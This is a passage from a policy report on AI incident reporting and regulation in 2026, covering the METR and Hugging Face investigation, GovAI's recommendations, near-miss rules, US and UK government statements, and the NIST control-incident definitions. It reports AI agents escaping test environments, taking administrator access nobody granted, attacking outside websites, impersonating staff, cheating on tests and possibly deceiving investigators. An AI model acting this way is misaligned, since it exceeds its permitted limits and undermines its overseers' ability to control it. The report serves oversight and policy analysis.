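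- The researchers could not question the unreleased model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception.

METR had proposed a broader investigation in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigation would trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

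A footnote in METR's report describes a less visible drawback of voluntary access. The researchers knew that their findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. An agency with a legal right to investigate, as the NTSB has after an air crash, would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

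### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 GovAI proposed seven changes to the reporting rules in American states and the EU:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify which agent was responsible for an action.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
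6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two changes would have the most immediate effect, because nearly all the incidents in the table happened during training or testing, and none is known to have injured anyone. Without these changes, a stricter deadline or a larger fine would apply to very few events.

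The Hugging Face case also supports the fourth and fifth. For four days after Hugging Face's announcement, the two companies held matching evidence without knowing it. Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's server, and OpenAI had files containing stolen Hugging Face credentials. A reliable way to identify agents might have helped them connect this evidence sooner. Better preserved data would have helped METR, because many of its transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity. OpenAI also said it could not supply exact timestamps for individual actions in the time available.

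Only the seventh recommendation deals directly with what happens after the investigation. It matters because OpenAI had investigated and repaired its software server in early July, yet agents found another way out within days. A regulator that checked only whether OpenAI had repaired the original flaw would have missed the second way out.

None of the seven would necessarily have helped Australia. A report to California or the EU reaches a foreign government whose website was breached only if the authority that receives the report passes it on. Developers may need a separate duty to tell the affected party, and a known contact to send the notice to.

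### Whether the law should require reports of near misses

The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other early signs of trouble. It argues that a broad duty to report would bury serious warnings under minor ones, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently. It also fears that companies would share less with one another if a voluntary warning might create a legal duty.

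The early warnings inside OpenAI offer a way to test both positions. Suppose a law had required near misses to be reported within a set time after staff first saw evidence of one. The attack on Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July.

| Warning inside OpenAI | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: forbidden internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
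| 27 June: agents using a server to communicate and reach other systems | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: evidence that agents had administrator control of the server | 8 July | 20 July |

Officials would have received three warnings before the attack under a 72-hour deadline and one under California's 15-day deadline. GovAI's proposal could therefore have given them useful notice, but much would have depended on the details.

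Even a prompt report might have changed nothing. OpenAI's own specialists did not see why they should stop the test on 27 June, and an official reading a short written report might have agreed. The company might also have decided that a warning was too minor to report. A rule would work better if it named an observable event, such as an agent gaining administrator access that nobody had given it. OpenAI's staff found evidence of this on 5 July and could have recognised it without predicting an attack.

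The Forum's alternative had a fair chance to work, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all belonged to its sharing agreement. On 6 July, OpenAI told the maker of the server software about a flaw, but no public account appears to describe a warning to other Forum members about agents escaping and working together. Such a warning might have been useful, since all four companies later disclosed incidents of agents reaching outside systems. The Forum keeps its exchanges confidential, so it may have passed on a warning that outsiders never heard about.

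The Forum's concern about volume is justified for failed attempts. OpenAI calls cheating on tests a common problem in all current frontier models. If a developer runs a million agents a month and one in 10,000 tries to get around a restriction, a duty to report every attempt would produce 100 reports a month from that company alone. If only one in 50 attempts succeeds, a duty to report only successful ones would produce two a month, few enough for officials to read properly.

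The definition should also count episodes rather than agents or messages. The Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents, and officials would have learned less from a separate report on each agent than from a single good account of the whole attack.

A hybrid regime could therefore require reports when an agent defeats a control, even if this harms nobody, and leave the reporting of failed attempts voluntary. Aviation makes a similar distinction between compulsory and voluntary reports. Such a regime would also meet the Forum's request for definitions tied to concrete thresholds.

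The concern about candour is harder to settle. As Hoefer points out, a candid report could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Keeping near-miss reporting voluntary lets a company avoid that risk only by writing nothing down, because a lawyer can obtain a voluntary report too. GovAI's proposed safe harbour is a better answer, though nobody has tested one for AI. In October federal agencies created a voluntary channel for reporting near misses, which may provide some evidence.

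### Two reports that no law required

Two small organisations set a more encouraging example of voluntary disclosure on 13 November, when they published accounts of a test that went wrong in October. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises these accounts.

Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They tried to break into the site and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site. They detected the switch and twice returned to the real site, but nobody was harmed.

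Trajectory's account included its own mistakes, such as a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch also published an account and proposed three minimum standards for such tests: informed consent beforehand, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterwards. Consent would be the biggest change for victims, because a website owner who knew about a test in advance could watch for stray agents instead of learning about them weeks later.

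Neely thinks Trajectory was candid because it knew that Epoch would publish too. That is plausible, but the same pressure exists only when the victim knows what happened. Australia did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI told it, and an incident that stays inside a developer's own systems has no outside victim who could publish an account. Neely also concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open.

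The case shows another gap in the state laws. A firm that only tests other companies' models would have no duty to report even if the laws defined an incident more broadly. The Meta and Google cases also came from a contractor's tests, so legislators who want to learn about such failures may have to require reports from testers as well as developers.

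## Binding rules held in reserve in Washington and London

Trajectory and Epoch published their reports voluntarily. In 2026 the American and British governments also let most AI developers decide whether to publish such reports, but officials in both countries hinted that they might eventually require them to.

### Voluntary testing before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary framework for testing the most powerful AI models before release. Officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. Agencies also had to write classified benchmarks to decide which models are capable enough to qualify.

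The government can therefore learn about a dangerous capability before the public has access to it. The 2023 order, which required companies to hand over their test results, had a similar aim.

Officials considered compulsion this time too, and discussed requiring government approval for new models, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for each voluntary review, while some in the industry wanted as few as 14. Trump postponed the signing in May, saying he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, had objected to it. After the signing, Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could fit the review into their usual release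 preparations, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the final order also expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence, permit or advance approval for developing or distributing a model. This lowers p, the probability in the bargaining formula that a company's refusal leads to a mandate, but not to zero, because Congress could still pass a law and the president could sign a different order.

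Companies' participation would be weak evidence that the order changed anything, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had done so in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI responded to the order by calling for compulsory federal testing. The Decoder notes that this could also benefit OpenAI's business, since large, well-funded companies would pass a compulsory review more easily than smaller rivals.

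A company can avoid the framework without openly refusing to take part. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that companies have significant influence over which models the framework covers, and Sacks says it is meant only for models that are a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities. A developer could therefore avoid review by describing its new model as a minor update. The review takes place before release, so it would not cover a prototype that the developer uses only internally.

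Outsiders cannot easily check whether companies take part as intended. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that the government is not publishing the framework and that only participating companies will know its details.

### A promise that may become law "over time"

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also signed an executive order that day directing agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which explains the wording of later federal documents.

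Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describe four promises:

1. The company will have internal controls to monitor its models, including controls to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems.
2. An internal team will make sure that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor will evaluate both the controls and the team's work.
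4. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the team and review the auditor's findings.

None of these is a promise to tell the government or a rival about an incident. An auditor might come across an unreported incident, but its findings go to the company's own board.

The document says that turning some of the measures into law may make sense "over time". This resembles Wildeford's account of how voluntary practices develop into rules, but the document does not specify which measures, when, or what would have to happen first. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, no binding rule would follow unless officials or Congress chose to act.

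The companies later accepted some deadlines. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, published after a meeting with government officials, the companies promised to set up their teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. The White House said they wanted the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. These dates make the promises easier to check, though a company could meet all of them without disclosing any incidents.

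The Cato Institute also points out that the commitment covers only the companies that signed it. A new developer could ignore it unless courts eventually treated its terms as normal practice for the whole industry.

### How the FTC could enforce a promise

Besides antitrust law, the FTC enforces a law against deceptive business practices. A company that publicly promises something and then doesn't do it may have deceived its customers. The commission could use this law against a developer as follows:

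1. It identifies a public claim, for example that an independent auditor checks the developer's controls.
2. It gathers evidence that the claim was false or misleading.
3. It shows that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them.
4. It reaches a settlement or brings a case, and obtains an order that tells the company what to change.
5. If the company breaks the order, the commission can seek fines.

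Fines therefore usually come only after a second failure. This is slower than a reporting law that allows a penalty for the first concealed incident.

Vague promises are also hard to enforce. The Cato Institute asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect the company from a lawsuit. A specific claim, such as that an auditor visited in December, is much easier to disprove.

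The bigger problem for information sharing is that the commission can enforce only the promises companies have made. A signatory that keeps quiet about an incident has not clearly broken any of the four promises. If one developer told its customers that it reported every incident within three days and then took five, the commission might have a case against it. A rival that had promised nothing about reporting would be safer, so enforcing public promises can encourage companies to promise less.

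The commission can also require companies to file reports and answer written questions, as NHTSA can, even if they have made no promises. In principle, it could ask every large developer about its incidents without first accusing any of them of deception.

### A duty with no stated penalty

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first major statement followed Anthropic's disclosure of the practice visa forms and the false police tip.

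The Force told AI companies to report security breaches immediately and repair the damage. It called this "not optional" and a critical duty of national security, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, also quotes the Force's warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". RMF24 notes that the statement specified no penalty for late reports or inadequate repairs.

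*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the directive did not create a mandatory regime, because no law backed it.

The statement also demanded "immediate and full transparency" from Anthropic, a company that had come forward. A competitor with a similar incident in its logs might conclude that it should report faster, or that disclosure leads to a public rebuke while silence may not.

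As with a threat to a whole industry, a company's incentive to report depends on how much its own conduct changes its chance of punishment. Suppose some government action would cause a developer a loss of 10. If the developer thinks the chance of that action is 40% if it stays silent and 30% if it reports, reporting reduces its expected loss by only (0.4 − 0.3) × 10 = 1. If reporting would lower the chance to 5%, the reduction would be 3.5. A vague threat can therefore frighten companies and still give them little reason to report.

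The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120 days it has to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due by 12 February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force also asked the president's council of science advisers to evaluate risks in three areas, including the control and accountability of models.

### A federal definition of a control incident

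On 16 October the federal standards agency NIST, the intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. Its definitions are broader than those in the state laws.

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the operator's ability to oversee the agents. It can happen during development, testing or use, and counts even if no outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

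"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. The table applies the definitions to invented cases.

| Event | Likely category |
|---|---|
| During a test, an agent gives itself administrator access to a server | Control incident |
| An agent finds a way out of its test environment, but a network filter stops it | Near miss |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Control incident |
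| An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent follows them and steals data | Not primarily a control incident, because an attacker instructed the agent |
| A spy copies a model's weights without the help of an agent | Cybersecurity incident only |

The July attack on Hugging Face would easily fit the definition of a control incident, even though it fell below California's threshold. In late 2026, mandatory state rules in the United States therefore defined incidents more narrowly than a voluntary federal document did.

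The National Law Review summarises the three practices on reporting:

- **Affected parties.** Developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not the final target. They should share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident, and lessons with other companies involved in building or testing the system.
- **Government.** Developers should first meet any legal duty to report. They should then voluntarily send information on control incidents and near misses to CAISSI, NIST's AI centre, and to the NSA's AI security centre. These reports should explain the agents' unsanctioned actions as well as which systems they got into.
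- **The public.** Developers should share information publicly when and where they are required to.

The request for an explanation could be especially useful because, as METR's investigation showed, a developer can fix the wrong thing if it misunderstands what its agents were trying to do.

The practices could gain some legal force without action by Congress. A National Law Review article expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and thinks the definitions will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence parties demand in lawsuits. But it also advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that the findings can stay legally privileged, and a company that does this may share less evidence even if it preserves better evidence.

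The definitions are not yet precise enough to support a trigger. The agencies left a scale for incident severity to future work, so a government could not set a condition such as "three severe incidents in a year" without first defining "severe". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists sharing incident information among the areas that need more work.

### Relief from liability

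Less than a month after the practices appeared, the Force turned from warnings to incentives. At a White House meeting on 12 November, it advised agencies to limit companies' liability for at least 12 months. Accounts of the meeting differ on which companies would benefit.

According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, an unnamed official said the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. The official thought agencies' older standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. Bloomberg saw this as a shift from the administration's earlier willingness to punish companies for unsafe products.

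Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI overwhelms. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Center for Strategic and International Studies newsletter, similarly reports relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, including those that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* treats standards for developers' reports and legal protection for operators of critical infrastructure as separate topics.

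The difference matters if, for example, an AI developer's agent breaks into a hospital through a server that the hospital had failed to update. If the relief is for victims, the hospital could report the attack with less fear of a penalty for its poor security, but the developer would get no relief. This narrower interpretation seems more likely because three of the four accounts fit it better.

Relief for victims could still put pressure on developers, because a developer is less likely to keep its part in an attack secret if more victims report attacks. This would not help when the victim never notices the attack, as happened with Australia's Medicare portal.

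Even if the relief covers developers too, it may be too small. In the earlier example, a developer lost 4 units by reporting a flaw and gained 1.5. Suppose regulators were responsible for 1 of those 4 units, and lawsuits, embarrassment and staff time for the other 3. If agencies promised not to act, the developer would still lose 3 units by reporting, twice what it gains.

Several other limits apply:

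- The Force gave advice, and each agency has to decide whether to follow it.
- Limits on federal regulators would not stop customers or state governments from suing.
- A company that reported an incident in the eleventh month would need to know whether it was still protected in the thirteenth.

Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) reports that the government did not clarify whether the relief would replace or extend the 2015 cyber law. By contrast, a pilot can look up the filing deadline and the exclusions before reporting to NASA's system.

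The case for some protection is reasonable. A policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) applies the familiar concerns about liability, antitrust and reputation to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Relief from regulators addresses part of the liability concern. Infobae reports that The Next Web doubts the industry will volunteer bad news at all.

The October warning and the November relief could work together, as penalties and waivers do in aviation, but Washington has not yet connected them. The Force has not said what happens to a developer that conceals an incident, so developers cannot tell what consequences they would avoid by reporting one.

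Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief and a vice chair of the Force, is responsible for developing protocols for AI companies to report cyber incidents to the government, according to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*. After the November meeting, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting.

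### Britain's condition for regulating

British ministers have come closer to stating a condition for making rules binding. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' agreement and has no legal power to demand access. In summer 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a minister responsible for AI, said the government would consider regulating if voluntary testing no longer protected the public.

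The previous, Conservative government had taken a similar position in February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. It said it would consider binding measures if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, it doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and it concluded that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Any such measure would also have to be targeted and not unduly harm innovation or competition.

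This is more detailed than Narayan's statement, but the test is demanding because all the conditions must be met. A minister who accepted that voluntary measures were failing could still decide that the available remedy would do too much harm to innovation. The conditions identify the issues the government would debate, but not the point at which it would settle them.

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Narayan's statement was a retreat from that promise, which did not depend on voluntary measures failing first.

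In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with the risk to human rights, a much broader subject than the sharing of safety information. It wanted legislation without waiting for evidence that voluntary testing had failed.

That evidence could be difficult to obtain. The institute learns about a model mainly by testing it, so if a developer stopped cooperating, the government would also lose information about whether the public was still safe. It would be easier to observe that a developer had stopped cooperating than to prove that its model was dangerous. The government could say, for example, that it would introduce a prepared bill if any frontier developer released a model in Britain without giving the institute four weeks to test it.

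### Scoring the statements

The table scores each statement on whether it contains something that could be part of a trigger. These scores are again judgements.

| Statement | Indicator | Threshold | Who observes | Review date | Consequence prepared | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Joint Commitment | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
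| Force's October statement | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Ten practices | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| November advice | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Britain, February 2024 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Britain, summer 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

The ten practices get the only full mark, for defining events that a government could count. But the agencies would see only the events that companies chose to report. The Joint Commitment gets partial marks because outsiders could check whether a company had an auditor, and the auditor could observe its controls. Its deadlines cover the companies' preparations and do not commit the government to reviewing whether the voluntary approach works.

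The November advice expires after 12 months, and agencies could then return to ordinary enforcement. That would restore the risk of penalties for poor security, but it would not introduce penalties for failing to share information.

None of the statements in the table includes a threshold. The chemical programme and the 1998 car makers' agreement both scored better, but the threats that accompanied them still took years to carry out. The table omits the committee's call for legislation because it was unconditional.

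### The case for leaving conditions vague

Governments have reasons not to commit themselves. The June order says America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump had also worried that the earlier draft would weaken the country in its competition with China. The Cato Institute criticizes the gaps in the Joint Commitment but values the flexibility to adapt to fast-changing AI systems. A condition written in 2024 might have covered chatbots' answers but missed agents that break into other companies' computers.

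Secrecy can also have a purpose. If the government published the exact hacking score at which a model qualified for review, a developer might train its model to score just below it. Lyon and Maxwell found that companies may do more voluntarily when they are unsure how easily campaigners can organise against them, which gives some support to keeping companies uncertain.

Critics respond that vagueness gives officials too much power. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Engadget before the June order's release that an opaque process could let an administration block a model for political reasons while citing security. The Cato Institute similarly objects that, under the Joint Commitment, a company does not know whether the penalty for breaking its promises would be a lawsuit, a fine or export controls that effectively shut its product out of the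 market. Cato cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning of how officials could abuse such discretion.

The critics' argument is stronger for incident reporting than for capability tests. A government can require companies to report an agent's unauthorised administrator access within 72 hours without revealing a secret benchmark or making predictions about the next generation of models. It could also specify exactly what companies must report while keeping its discretion over the punishment. When the Force demanded reports in October, it neither defined the events nor named a penalty.

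### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed more durable rules. Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have worked on a proposal with Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have put forward a proposal in the House.

The House proposal appears to be the Great American AI Act, which Mondaq described in July as a bipartisan discussion draft. It would require developers to be more transparent and undergo outside audits, and would override state laws on AI development for three years. If the override covered incident reporting, the bill could suspend New York's and Illinois's requirements soon after they take effect in January 2027. Whether the government ended up with more information would depend on what the federal bill required in their place.

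Anthropic has also drafted legislation, with thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, close to the figures in the states' definition of catastrophic risk. These thresholds might be sensible for deciding which dangers a developer must plan for. But if they also determined which incidents a developer had to report, none of the known agent incidents of 2026 would have come close to qualifying.

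None of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House also showed little sign of urgency. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that members of a cybersecurity subcommittee suggested at a hearing on 2 December that existing law might already provide suitable means of enforcement.

The midterm elections in November changed the prospects for all of them. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and IBTimes UK expects the administration to face more pressure for tougher oversight. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Thune will no longer lead the Senate majority and Cruz will no longer chair the Senate commerce committee, so they will have less control over which bills advance. Trump can still veto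 bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Force's report is due less than six weeks after the new Congress begins.
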